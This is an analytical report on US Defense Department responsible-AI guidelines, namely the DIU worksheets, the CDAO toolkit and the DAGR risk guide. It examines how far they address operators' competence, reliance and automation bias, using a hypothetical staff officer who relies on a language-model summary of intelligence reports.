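# Responsible AI toolkits and development guidelines in defense: what they say about end users

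## What the guidelines are and what it would mean to cover end users

Responsible AI guidelines in defense are documents that a military organization gives to the people who plan, buy, build and test its AI systems, so that they address safety, legal and ethical questions before a system reaches the field. In the United States, the main guidelines are lists of questions that a project team (program manager, vendor, developers, testers) answers in writing. The end user, or operator, is someone outside this team who uses the fielded system in their work.

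Readers can easily lose sight of the operator in these texts, partly because "user" can mean someone else. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes the best known of the lists, a toolkit. In the public announcement, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), "the user" is the project team member whom the toolkit guides through its assessments. The announcement also mentions the soldier or analyst who will later use the system, but as one of several audiences whose confidence the department hopes to win.

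### From principles to toolkit

The US Department of Defense (DoD, which the Trump administration rebranded the Department of War in 2025) announced five ethical principles for AI on February 24, 2020, according to *AI Ethical Principles* from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the forerunner of CDAO. The principles say that DoD's use of AI is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, credits the recommendations to the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel under Eric Schmidt, which had consulted for 15 months. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions, so they cover document-sorting programs as well as weapons.

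The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the DoD body that buys prototypes from commercial firms, began building the principles into its purchasing in March 2020 and tried out methods on several of its own AI prototypes, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. In November 2021 it published the resulting Responsible AI Guidelines, with worksheets for project teams. Jared Dunnmon, then technical director of DIU's AI portfolio, described the guidelines to Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, as a step-by-step framework for AI companies, DoD stakeholders and program managers. "Stakeholders" could include operators, though Dunnmon did not mention them specifically.

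Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks meanwhile wanted something for the whole department. In a memorandum of May 2021 she restated the five principles and told officials to develop tools, policies and guidance for them. In June 2022 she signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) announced. The Pathway assigns more than 60 "lines of effort", or tasks, to offices across DoD, under six headings that it calls tenets:

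- RAI governance: oversight structures, including ways for users and developers to report concerns.
- Warfighter trust: training for operators, together with testing and monitoring of systems.
- AI product and acquisition lifecycle: attention to risk from the start of a project.
- Requirements validation: a check that systems match operational needs.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: shared understanding with allies, industry and universities.
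- AI workforce: recruitment and education of the people who work on AI in DoD.

The toolkit was one of the Pathway's main products. MeriTalk reported that CDAO first released it only to DoD employees, in September 2023. CDAO opened an interactive version to the public on November 14 of that year. It calls the toolkit a "voluntary process" for tracking and improving how well a project fits the principles.

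A version of the toolkit for generative AI, which produces text or images, followed on December 11, 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it keeps the original's structure and much of its content, and adds new or altered questions, 33 more tools and a guide for deciding whether generative AI suits the job. DoD issued a new AI strategy in 2026, but CDAO's overview page, *Responsible AI*, still presented the principles, the Pathway and both toolkits in September of that year.

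### The words that concern people

Three of the five principles mostly describe systems. "Equitable" is about unintended bias in AI capabilities, "reliable" is about testing them within defined uses, and "governable" is about the ability to detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. A person presumably switches the system off, but the principle describes what engineers must build and doesn't cover what that person must know to act in time.

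The "responsible" and "traceable" principles address personnel directly. Under the first, "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Under the second, DoD is to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development process and the methods for operating it. Both requirements depend heavily on what counts as "appropriate", which neither principle defines.

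Emelia Probasco examined this wording in a 2022 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She advised DoD to borrow most of its vocabulary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that was then drafting a framework for AI risk. She made an exception for "responsible" and "traceable" because NIST had no equivalent. Unlike NIST, which advises developers and informs the public, DoD has authority over both developers and users, so it can order users to understand the AI systems they use.

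The vagueness of "appropriate understanding" is harder to excuse in military guidelines than in civilian ones. A civilian regulator might not address operator competence because it lacks power over operators, but an armed force trains and certifies its people and can forbid them to use equipment until they qualify. Probasco asked "which service members will be qualified through what process" before they may act with an AI system. She thought this was mostly a matter of people rather than technology, and left it to the policymakers who write operational concepts, combat orders, personnel policies and, most importantly, training.

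The Pathway offers a partial answer. Its warfighter trust tenet aims at "a standard level of technological familiarity and proficiency for system operators", as reproduced in slides by Carol Smith of the Software Engineering Institute (Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*). This is more specific than the principle because it refers to operators and their proficiency. But of the four topics Smith lists under the tenet, only the first, education and training for warfighters, is directly about the user. The others are a framework for testing, research on adversarial attacks, and real-time monitoring with confidence metrics and feedback.

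*The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, a presentation by Brooks, DoD's lead scientist for responsible AI tools, shows a similar imbalance. It sets out the life of an AI system from the first idea to daily use. The final step is "Trained end user monitors outputs", which mentions training only in the word "Trained".

### A staff officer and a summary

A hypothetical case helps show what the guidelines would have to cover. A staff officer at a headquarters has forty intelligence reports on activity at a port and two hours before a briefing. A language model condenses the reports into one page. The officer reads it and drafts a recommendation to the commander on whether to move a surveillance aircraft. In one of the reports, a source could not confirm that ships were loading vehicles, but the summary presents the loading as fact. The summary is clearly written,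 and nothing in it indicates the error.

Whether the officer catches the error depends first on competence, which means being able to use the tool and to notice when it is wrong. Knowing how to operate the tool is the smaller part of this. The officer also needs to know that language models can drop a qualification such as "unconfirmed", and how to trace a sentence back to the report behind it. Some knowledge of ports helps too. The tool's design can make all of this easier or harder. Probasco uses NIST's distinction between explainability, which concerns how the system works inside, and interpretability, which concerns what its output means for the task. She argues that a junior operator under time pressure needs to interpret a recommendation correctly and may not need to know how the system reached it, whereas people with more time may need that explanation to question the assumptions behind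 the recommendation. The staff officer has two hours and is probably closer to the second group.

Reliance is what the officer does with the model's output, whether accepting, checking, changing or rejecting it, and competence does not determine it. Trust is an attitude, so an officer who distrusts the model may still paste its summary into the briefing when time is short. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right, which in this case might mean reading all forty reports by hand and missing the briefing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. An officer who scored well in training can still show this bias on a busy day, so training records are weak evidence of reliance.

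DoD calls the desirable state "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence about how a system performs. CDAO's overview page applies the term to "the technology and its employment", so it also covers how people use the system. If testers find that 98 of every 100 summaries are faithful to the reports, they have evidence about the technology, but testing the model alone cannot show how officers handle the other two. The evidence also goes out of date. In Probasco's example, an image classifier at first recognizes missile carriers correctly 99.99 percent of the time, then drifts to 98 percent. The confidence an operator formed when first learning the system is then no longer justified.

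This goal is in some tension with another benefit that Brooks claims for responsible AI, a lighter cognitive load. The idea is that operators who have assurance about a system can focus on the mission. But if the staff officer reads the summary less closely as a result, he or she may not notice that "unconfirmed" is missing. Reading less closely is reasonable only if the testers' evidence covers this kind of report, so the officer has to know whether it does.

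The model formally decides nothing, since the officer makes the recommendation and the commander makes the choice. How much of the recommendation is the officer's own in practice depends on their time, information and authority. If the briefing is in ten minutes, or the officer can't access the forty reports, or headquarters expects summaries to go through unaltered, the officer signs a recommendation that the model has largely shaped. Under the "responsible" principle, the officer is still answerable for it. Probasco connects the principle to the military's culture of command, in which commanders answer for their inaction as well as their actions, and adds that nobody can hold a person accountable without a clear record of the events that led to the outcome. She doesn't specify what the record should contain. For the staff officer, it would need to show at least which summary they saw and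 whether they could have opened the reports behind it.

A text can cover one of these matters well and miss the others. Good training does not extend the ten-minute deadline, and requiring a human to make the final decision does not help if that person cannot spot the error.

### Four levels of specification

A guideline can merely mention a matter, include a question about it, require evidence about it, or set a standard that an answer can fail, so the presence of words like "training" or "trust" is not enough to count as coverage. The wordings below show these differences for training. Seeded errors are mistakes that testers deliberately plant in the output. The figure of nine in ten is invented and does not come from any DoD document.

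| Level | Example | What is enough to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the matter | "Train users." | Any training at all |
| Asks a question | "How are users trained?" | Any answer, such as "with a one-hour briefing" |
| Requires evidence | "Attach test results." | Any results, good or bad |
| Sets a standard | "Users find nine of ten seeded errors." | Only results that reach the mark |

The last two rows differ more than they appear to. If a project team tests twenty officers and they find three in ten of the seeded errors, the team meets the evidence requirement simply by attaching the results. A careful reviewer may well object to fielding the tool, but would have to rely on their own judgment, because the requirement sets no minimum acceptable result.

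By this measure, the "traceable" principle only mentions operator competence. The warfighter trust tenet calls for a standard level of proficiency, which sounds like the top of the scale, but neither its description nor its goal, as Smith gives them, specifies a level. Someone would still have to write the standard, either for the department or for each system.

A text at a higher level is not always better. Brooks lists the wide diversity of uses across DoD first among the problems the toolkit's designers faced, and they responded by making it modular and tailorable. Probasco observes that a one percent error rate means something different in a lethal system than in a logistics tool. A single pass mark for every operator in DoD would be far too strict for some and dangerously lax for others. This is a good argument against one pass mark for the whole department, but a weaker one against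 having any, because a guideline can require each team to set its own before testing and to hold the system back if operators miss it. Such a rule would still be a standard in the full sense, with the figure chosen by people who know the job.

Standards can also measure the wrong thing. If the seeded errors are misspelled place names, officers may find all ten and still not notice that the word "unconfirmed" has been left out. Probasco warns that even the best definitions cannot prevent disaster when people treat risk management as "simple box-checking exercises", and people can treat a pass mark the same way. A project team could learn more from an open question than from a badly chosen test if the question leads them to watch three staff officers work. But the question does not require this, and a team in a hurry can answer it in a sentence.

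## The Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 worksheets

DIU wrote its worksheets because vendors asked what they had to do to be "traceable" or "governable", and DoD's five ethical principles didn't include a method. Jared Dunnmon explained the background to Federal News Network. The vendors were taking part in a process in which DIU and a partner elsewhere in DoD agree on a need, publish a short solicitation and put a company under contract within months. The company then has a year or two to show that its product works. If it meets the partner's success criteria, DIU can expand the purchase across DoD under the same flexible type of contract.

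Public controversy also played a part. MeriTalk quotes the guidelines as referring to "increased attention on the ethical aspects" of AI. VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) reports that thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a military surveillance project. A DIU spokesperson told VentureBeat that the guidelines would help shape how private companies behave.

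### Who wrote them and who answers

DIU released the guidelines on November 15, 2021, after 18 months of work, according to Vergun. They consist of a report, *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice*, and three worksheets, one each for planning, development and deployment. Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines* reports that members of DIU's AI group drafted the guidelines with researchers from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute names two of its staff who helped: Carol Smith, a human-machine interaction researcher, and Alexandrea Van Deusen, a design researcher.

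DIU therefore had help from people who study how humans use machines. In her slides *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022), Smith warns that trusting a system beyond its capabilities may lead to misuse, and she mentions automation bias. She wants people to keep responsibility for final decisions that affect someone's life, health or reputation, and to be able to override a system's significant decisions. This framework is hers, not DIU's, so it can't show what the worksheets require. But she traces much of it to a blog post from March 2020, the month DIU began its work, so those ideas were available to the drafters.

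The Defense Innovation Unit says that technology vendors, DoD partners and its own program managers must answer the questions. It does not include operators in that list. A DoD partner may well involve operators, because it is the organization with the need, but its representative may never use the system. Dunnmon and Smith told Emerj that the principles had shown a need for practical guidance for the "technology development and acquisition workforce".

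Accounts differ on how far these groups are obliged to answer. IAPP's *Department of Defense issues responsible AI guidelines*, citing MIT Technology Review, called the guidelines "required" for outside developers, and *Ethics for an Automated Army* said that contractors "must follow" them, but Dunnmon said DIU offered them "not as DoD policy". Both descriptions can be true because, as DIU later explained, a contract can require a company to complete the worksheets even though no statute does.

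### Planning

Dunnmon compared the guidelines to three flow charts, one for each phase. The team begins planning by defining what the system should do, how to measure its performance, and what baseline to compare it with, normally the current way of doing the job. Dunnmon said a team that can't answer these questions clearly won't be able to tell whether the rest of the effort is worth it.

Because a person usually does the job now, a team can answer this first question with a metric that includes people, even though the question appears to concern only the model. For the staff officer's summarizer, the team could measure the share of summaries that are faithful to the reports, which requires only the model and a set of reports. It could instead count the errors that reach the commander when officers work from the summaries and compare them with the errors that reach the commander now, which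 requires watching officers at work. The partner's success criteria are also a good place for a standard on operator performance, such as a maximum number of errors that may get past the officers.

The choice of baseline also affects the estimate of time saved. If an officer needs ninety minutes to check a summary properly against forty reports, a tool that writes the summary in ten seconds saves much less time than a team would estimate by timing the model alone.

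The next question is who owns the data, where it came from and why the team believes it is relevant. The answer affects the operator indirectly. If developers trained the summarizer mostly on news articles, it may mishandle the qualifications in intelligence reports, and an officer who knew this would watch for any that were missing. But the team can record the data's origin in full without telling the officer.

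In the third question, as Dunnmon paraphrases it, DIU asks teams whether they have made "a concentrated effort to identify your stakeholders and end users". IAPP's summary also mentions procedures for identifying the technology's users and the people it could harm. In one respect this is more specific than the "traceable" principle, which refers only to "relevant personnel" without defining the term. A team that has to identify its end users must at least decide whether they are staff officers, junior analysts or the commander.

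A team can identify its users without describing what they can do. "Intelligence staff at the headquarters" is an acceptable answer to a question about who the end users are, but it leaves out whether these people have used a language model before, how long they have for each summary and whether they can open the original reports. The team also doesn't have to meet users to list them. The question reaches the second of the four levels, since any plausible list is an answer. Its main value may be that a reviewer who sees "intelligence staff" on the worksheet can then ask the team whether it has spoken to any.

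The next step is harms modeling, a structured attempt to foresee who a system could harm and how, before anyone builds it. The DIU worksheets include a risk assessment at this stage, intended to give the project team a common understanding of the risks. Operators can appear in the model as people who are harmed or as people who contribute to the harm. If the team writes, "The summary may contain errors," the obvious remedy is a better model. If it writes, "An officer with ten minutes left passes on a false report of loading, and the commander moves the aircraft," the remedies include a later deadline or a second reader. Only the second version addresses how people rely on the system, and the team is more likely to write it if someone present knows how headquarters work.

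The last planning matter is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the system, or to the old way of working, when something goes wrong. Rollback is mainly a matter of who in the organization decides and by what process, but it also depends on operators, who are often the first to notice a fault and have to do the work without the system if it goes offline. A rollback plan that covers only software will not reveal that, after two years of relying on summaries, a headquarters may have newer officers who have never read forty reports in two hours.

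### Development

The development worksheet, for use while engineers are building the system, includes a question about preventing people from manipulating the data or outputs, deliberately or by accident. An adversary might plant false reports about the port, or a faulty script might cut off the end of each report before the model receives it. Engineers and security staff can deal with most of this. An alert operator is a further safeguard, but a weak one against a forgery that reads like an ordinary report.

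Another question is who has the authority to change the system and certify the change. CDAO's toolkit later covered the same question in Tradewind's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*. The question concerns the organization, but every change also affects the operator. An officer learns over several months that the summarizer is reliable on ship names and unreliable on dates. After an update the reverse may be true, and the officer will then be cautious about the wrong thing. A team can name an excellent certifying authority and still not warn the officers about the change.

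The part of the worksheets on verifying single outputs comes closest to the staff officer's situation. The team considers an interface through which someone can check an individual result rather than the system's average performance, which is of little use to an officer preparing one briefing from one summary.

How much such an interface helps the operator depends on who it is designed for. A developer investigating a fault may want the model's inputs and internal scores. The officer would benefit more from a link between each sentence and the report behind it, which would show within seconds that the source had not confirmed the loading. A confidence score beside the sentence would be a poor substitute, because the officer can't use it to check the claim. An interface for developers could satisfy a question about verification even if the officer still had only a plain page of text.

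The right interface makes checking possible but does not ensure it. The officer may not click the links, or may click the first three, find them correct and trust the rest. Testers could plant errors to find out whether officers check, but a question about whether an interface exists does not require them to. Neither Dunnmon's interview nor VentureBeat's outline of the guidelines mentions this interface, although both cover data and monitoring.

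Developers must also plan for audits of the system, VentureBeat reports. An audit reviews many outputs, often long after people have acted on them, so it would come too late to correct the briefing. It could still help settle who was accountable. But if the logs contain only the model's inputs and outputs, an auditor can see that "unconfirmed" is missing without being able to tell whether the officer had a fair chance to notice.

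### Deployment

The third worksheet covers the system after fielding. Dunnmon stressed this phase, telling Federal News Network that building an AI system is "a continuous process of maintenance and inquiry". The team continues to monitor what the model gets right and wrong, model harms, and consider whether the environment has changed too much for its original assumptions to hold. VentureBeat quotes an instruction to "confirm that new data doesn't degrade system performance", which teams are to do mainly through harms assessments and quality control.

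"Confirm" is a stronger word than any in the planning questions. A team can't confirm that performance has held up without measuring it, so this instruction reaches the third level and calls for evidence. That evidence is about the system, but operators change too, and Smith's slides include a chart of trust rising and falling with experience. An officer who opens every report in the first week may open none by the third month because the summaries have been good. A check on new data would find no fault, since neither the model nor the data has changed, but more errors would reach the commander. Continued harms assessment could detect this if the team includes officers' habits in it.

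Dunnmon also said that some organizations looked at what it takes to maintain an AI system and doubted it was worth the expense. He told them they might be right. The guidelines can therefore lead a partner to drop a project, at least because of cost.

The questions are sorted below by subject and level of specification. The levels are based on how DIU and the press have described the questions. The worksheets also contain detailed guidance for the people who fill them in, which may require more in places.

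| Worksheet | Matter | Mainly concerns | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Task, metric and baseline | Data and model | Question, though a team can add a standard |
| Planning | Data ownership and provenance | Data and model | Question |
| Planning | Stakeholders and end users | Operator, among others | Question |
| Planning | Harms modeling | Organization and people affected | Question |
| Planning | Rollback | Organization | Question |
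| Development | Manipulation of data or outputs | Data and model | Question |
| Development | Authority over changes | Organization | Question |
| Development | Verification of single outputs | Operator, if the interface is for them | Question |
| Development | Audit | Organization | Question |
| Deployment | Continued checks | Data and model | Evidence |

### Pizza by drone

DIU teaches the method with a civilian example, a service that delivers pizza by drone. Its workshop materials include a description of the drones, a planning worksheet for them and a guide for the session leader. Everyone in the room understands the job, and the example is also a good test of what the planning questions reveal about users. The answers that follow are invented for that test and are not DIU's.

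A team building a delivery drone might give its task as delivering pizzas within thirty minutes and its baseline as couriers in cars. Under stakeholders and end users, it might list customers, restaurant staff, remote supervisors and pedestrians. Under harms, it might write that a drone could land on someone, and under rollback, that the couriers will take over again. This is a respectable worksheet, but it mentions the operators only as "remote supervisors".

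Another team might describe the same supervisors in more detail. Each shift has four, none of them trained pilots, and each watches up to twelve drones. When a drone can't detect whether a garden is clear, it sends a picture, and the supervisor has eight seconds to approve the landing or send the drone away. From this answer, a reader can see that if three drones send pictures at the same time, the supervisor will probably approve at least one landing without looking properly. The team can test for this, and may have a reason to make the drones hover for longer.

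Both teams have answered the question about end users, but the second team chose to cover competence, reliance and the decision that stays with a person. A workshop leader can encourage the first team to do the same by asking how many drones a supervisor watches. Without a workshop leader, the quality of the answer depends on who fills in the sheet.

Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* describes two case studies of real projects in the original report. One is a healthcare project with Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic as technology partners, and the other is about countering foreign malign influence. If a clinician uses the health system, a medical board has already tested their ability to read scans, though probably not scans with an algorithm's suggestion on them. The analysts who would likely use the other system have no comparable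 license. Readers can therefore infer more about competence from the word "clinicians" on a list of end users than from "analysts".

### The limits DIU acknowledged

According to VentureBeat, Bryce Goodman, who wrote the report with Dunnmon, Smith and others, told MIT Technology Review that the guidelines were not meant as a cure-all. They can't offer a universally reliable way to fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and they might not apply to some proposed national security uses that have no route to responsible deployment. MIT Technology Review also noted that DIU did not address autonomous weapons.

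These admissions concern data, algorithms and kinds of use. An operator can have good data, a suitable algorithm and a legitimate task and still accept a wrong answer, which is a separate problem that fixing the data would not solve.

Goodman also claimed that no other guidelines in the US government went "into this level of detail", and the DIU spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive". That description fits the process, which gives teams a sequence of steps and worksheets to complete, but it is less accurate about results. DIU itself later wrote that a process is successful if the team has surfaced and documented its issues, even if it has not resolved them. A team can therefore succeed even if its officers miss most errors, as long as it documents this. DIU had a sensible reason for the rule, since it wanted vendors to disclose weaknesses without fear of a penalty.

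Dunnmon and Smith gave Emerj a list of benefits from the first projects, including clearer goals and roles, faster programs and some bad outcomes avoided. They gave no measurements, and none of the benefits specifically concerned operators' performance. The projects covered predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis, so a question that applied to all of them could hardly be very specific about any one operator's work.

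Goodman said that he and his colleagues had already given the report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Department of Transportation and ethics groups at three other agencies. Within DoD, CDAO built the guidelines and worksheets into its own toolkit, according to DoD's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*.

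## How the DoD toolkit works and who answers its questions

CDAO adopted DIU's questions and built a larger toolkit around them. It consists of a long assessment, a guide for scoring risks, and a list of software and templates that help teams act on what they find. Teams work through the toolkit in a web application, where many questions link to suitable tools. CDAO recommends that teams start at the beginning of a project and keep returning to the assessment, but they can also start midway or use only one part.

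### Six activities, seven stages

CDAO named the assessment SHIELD, after six activities:

- Set Foundations: the team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, foresees harms and opportunities, and lists them.
- Hone Operationalizations: it decides how to measure whether it is meeting the principles and dealing with the issues on its list.
- Improve and Innovate: it reduces the risks and looks for improvements beyond the minimum requirements.
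- Evaluate: it tests its progress against benchmarks.
- Log for Traceability: it checks that its documentation is in order and records lessons for other projects.
- Detect: it monitors the fielded system for declining performance and watches for new technology that could improve it.

*DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) divides the life of an AI product into seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, acquisition or development, testing, integration and deployment, and use. The activities roughly follow this order, though a stage can include more than one. Deployment, for example, has items for both evaluating and logging.

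Early on, the team writes Statements of Concern, short summaries of the risks and opportunities it has identified. These stay with the project from stage to stage. Without them, testers might never learn what worried the planners.

### One concern from stage to stage

Suppose a project team is buying the staff officer's summarizer, the one that left out the word "unconfirmed". The items in this example come from the original version of the toolkit, but the team and its answers are hypothetical.

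During ideation, the team writes, "The summary may present an unconfirmed report as fact, and the officer may pass it on to the commander." The next items in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* are to find a way to set and update the concern's priority, propose ways to reduce the concern, and begin thinking about how to assess whether they work. The team gives the concern a high priority and proposes linking each sentence of the summary to its source report.

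Another ideation item requires the team to consider how it will measure whether its mitigations reduce "cognitive load, moral injuries, dilemmas" and other burdens on operational users, commanders, developers and senior leaders. Measuring an officer's cognitive load requires studying officers, so a serious answer requires contact with them. But the item is only a question, and the team could answer it by writing "with a survey" without contacting any officers.

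In the assessment stage, the team decides whether AI suits the task at all, given its concerns and the available mitigations. Deciding against AI could remove the concern entirely. For example, a search tool that finds every report mentioning vehicles would save less time than a summarizer, but it would show the officer the source's own words.

If the team goes ahead, the vendor builds the links during development and testers then check the system. At deployment, CDAO asks whether operational testing has shown that the system works "in an operational context, on the operational hardware". A team could answer yes after running the software on the headquarters' computers, though a more ambitious one would take the question to require testing with officers working to a deadline. This stage also has items on training and a channel for flagging concerns. Once the system is in use, the team monitors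 its performance.

How well this works for the operator depends heavily on how the concern was first worded. Because the team's statement mentions the officer, a tester who reads it a year later has a reason to watch what officers do. If the team had written "The model may omit qualifiers", everyone could follow the toolkit's steps and the tester could still count omissions, find few and recommend closing the concern without ever watching an officer.

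### Scoring the concern

The US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* is a separate guide for judging how serious a risk is. It sorts risks into six groups: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. The operational group includes human-machine interaction, so an officer's misplaced reliance on a summary belongs there. According to Johnson and Hanna, a team's work with DAGR leads into the SHIELD assessment.

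DAGR also recommends that teams address risks in order, starting with data and continuing through infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operations, on the theory that work on the later layers will fail if the earlier ones are unsound. Operators have no layer of their own, although a team could consider them under accountability or model operations.

To score a risk, the team rates its probability as very unlikely (up to about 20 percent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) or very likely (81 and above). It then rates the consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme and looks up the score in a table. In DoD's example, a likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12, and the score falls to 4 once mitigation makes the risk very unlikely. Both scores are consistent with ranking each rating from one to four and multiplying the ranks (3 × 4 and 1 × 4).

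Suppose the summarizer team puts the chance that a false report reaches the commander in the first month at 60 percent and rates the consequence as major. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score of 3 × 3 = 9. The team then adds the links. If it expects officers to use them to catch half the errors, the chance falls to 30 percent and the score to 2 × 3 = 6. If officers catch only one error in ten, the chance is 54 percent, which still counts as likely, and the score stays at 9.

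Both cases have the same model and links and differ only in how the officers behave. A team that hasn't watched any officers can only guess at that behavior, so the score may depend mostly on a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

DoD lets decision makers set the acceptable level of risk. In one of its example rules, every risk must score below 6, there must be no risk of harm to people or the environment, and the total for each of the six groups must stay below 30. The summarizer would fail this rule even on the optimistic estimate. Someone more senior would then presumably have to decide whether to field it, since DoD says that such cases should be "escalated appropriately". A threshold like this is close to a standard in the full sense, because a system can fail it. But it applies to the team's own estimate, which need not come from a test, and DoD does not intend DAGR's questions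 as go/no-go criteria.

DAGR also includes a method for risks that pass from one AI system to another. The team estimates the strength of the dependency as a percentage, multiplies the first system's risk totals by it, and adds the results to the second system's totals. In DoD's example, a social total of 7 and a dependency of 30 percent add 2.1 points. The team could do this calculation if the summarizer fed a program that schedules surveillance flights. The method covers only dependencies between AI systems, so it doesn't apply to the staff officer's case, where the error passes through a person, who may stop it.

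DoD makes "the decision maker, commander, and warfighter" responsible for assessing risk throughout a system's life. The warfighter may well be the operator. However, commanders were given this responsibility without a version of DAGR suited to their job, which DoD left for possible later editions.

### The list of tools

The original toolkit lists about 70 tools, and the generative AI version lists about 100. Most of the original tools are open-source software. DoD offers them as illustrations in its *RAI Tools List* and does not endorse them. Its personnel still need the usual approval before using one.

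In CDAO's example, a project that detects and tracks objects can use tools for "competence estimation" to put part of the "governable" principle into practice. These tools estimate how fit the system is to judge a particular case, for instance by detecting inputs unlike its training data. This could help the staff officer if the summarizer marked an unusual report as one it might mishandle, though the officer might not notice the mark or know what to do about it.

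Johnson and Hanna describe the tools as support for developers, responsible AI practitioners and senior leaders. Their description does not include operators, although operators could benefit from how these groups use the tools.

### Nineteen roles

CDAO tags each item with the personas, or work roles, that it concerns. A responsibility matrix, known as RASCI after its five forms of involvement, shows what each persona has to do. The "responsible" person does the work, and the "accountable" person answers for it and gives final approval. "Supporting" personas help with the work, those "consulted" give their views before a decision, and those "informed" hear about progress or the result. A staff officer could be useful in several of these positions, for example by telling the team how long it takes to check a summary.

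CDAO adapted the personas from a DoD framework for the cyber workforce. Johnson and Hanna list nineteen, which the table groups by main function.

| Main task | Personas | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system or command its users | Users/stakeholders; mission commanders | 2 |
| Lead, specify or manage | Senior leader; functional requirements owner; program manager | 3 |
| Advise on ethics, risk and law | AI ethics and risk specialist; legal, ethical or policy expert | 2 |
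| Design for users and support adoption | Specialist in user experience, design, human-machine teaming or AI adoption | 1 |
| Build the system or handle its data | AI development team; AI engineer; one architect for the system and one for its data; data scientist, analyst, officer and steward; specialist in data operations | 9 |
| Test, secure or maintain | AI test and evaluation specialist; IT or cyber expert | 2 |

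Seventeen of the nineteen entries are people who build, test, manage or advise, or sixteen if "AI development team" is only a collective name for the entries after it. The other two are people who use the system, and they overlap because the toolkit treats mission commanders as a subset of users. "Users/stakeholders" is also very broad. It includes both junior intelligence analysts and staff officers, whose jobs may differ more than those of data analysts and data scientists, which the list separates.

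Counting roles does not measure influence. Nine data and engineering roles may reflect only how many specialties a large project employs, and one well-chosen operator could change a design more than any of them. The user experience specialist is also responsible for thinking about users, but may not know what happens at a headquarters ten minutes before a briefing.

The program manager is responsible for most of the assessment. According to the executive summary of CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the matrix saves program managers from having to know everything about a program or chase experts for answers. Operators mainly supply requirements at the start and feedback later.

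Between those two points, several groups restate the operators' requirements. In a formal acquisition program, as CDAO describes it, the user community identifies a need and sets operational requirements. A requirements owner turns these into functional requirements, acquisition staff turn those into performance specifications, and a development team builds the system under a program manager. The need can change at each step. For example, the staff officer might ask to see where every claim comes from. This could become "the system shall identify its sources" and then "each summary shall include a list of source reports". The system could meet that specification by listing forty titles at the bottom of the page, without showing the officer which report each claim came from.

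The web application also lets team members filter the assessment by persona, so that they see only the items relevant to their role. A data steward, for example, doesn't have to read about incident procedures. But an engineer who uses the filter may never see an item about the burden on operators, even though the engineer's choices affect that burden.

The application doesn't store answers either. According to the US Department of Defense, the only copies are the ones users save, and users can send them to anyone. A project team could therefore give its whole assessment to the headquarters that will use the summarizer, but if it doesn't, the officers there can't look it up.

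In some projects the operator and the builder are the same person. CDAO expects the toolkit to serve small teams, including "teams of one", that build a tool to meet a need they found themselves. If the staff officer built the summarizer, they would hold several personas at once and wouldn't need anyone to explain the deadline, but nobody independent would check the work.

CDAO has described the toolkit's audience in different ways. Its December 2024 launch notice presented the generative AI version as a resource for "GenAI project leaders". A later, undated page, which uses the department's new name, lists the intended participants as program managers, developers, acquisition teams, legal staff and end users. This is the clearest invitation to end users so far, though the list alone doesn't show which items they should answer or whether their answers could change anything.

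### Who is responsible for what

CDAO promised a tool for "responsibility flows", meaning who is responsible for which part of the work. The toolkit now includes a questionnaire on this, which repeats DIU's questions on manipulation, changes to the system, verification of individual outputs, audits and rollback. Many of the questions require a name or role, which makes it harder to answer with a plan that no one is responsible for.

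Some of the questions concern operators directly. In one, the team must state who will monitor any decline in the operational users' abilities. This would cover newer officers who have never had to work without the summarizer. The question is oddly placed among others about the condition of hardware, infrastructure and data, but it does treat operator skill as something that can deteriorate and that somebody has to watch. However, the team can answer it with just a name. They do not have to record how well officers could do the job at the start, and without that baseline the person named would struggle to detect a decline.

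Another question is whether the team has established lines of accountability for operational commanders and users. The team could simply answer "yes," but in the staff officer's case a good answer would explain what happens if the summary was wrong and the officer had no time to open the reports.

### Should the questions go to developers?

Putting most of the questions to the people who build a system makes sense because their choices affect every later use. If the vendor makes the system link each sentence of a briefing to its source, every officer who uses the system gets those links. A training course reaches only those who attend, and they forget some of it. CDAO asks whether teams have addressed the possible biases of designers and operational users, including automation bias, "through training or system design", which allows for both approaches.

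But technical design is only one of the three sources of automation bias that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examine in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*; the others are users and organizations. A developer can fix the page where the summary appears, but has less influence over how well the officer understands language models, and probably none over a headquarters that expects an answer in ten minutes.

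DoD's work is varied, which is another reason to be cautious about addressing operators directly. No single competence standard could suit both logistics and targeting, just as no single pass mark could. But projects could set their own standards for operators. CDAO already expects them to supply their own metrics and thresholds for some of its most important items, because they have the domain expertise.

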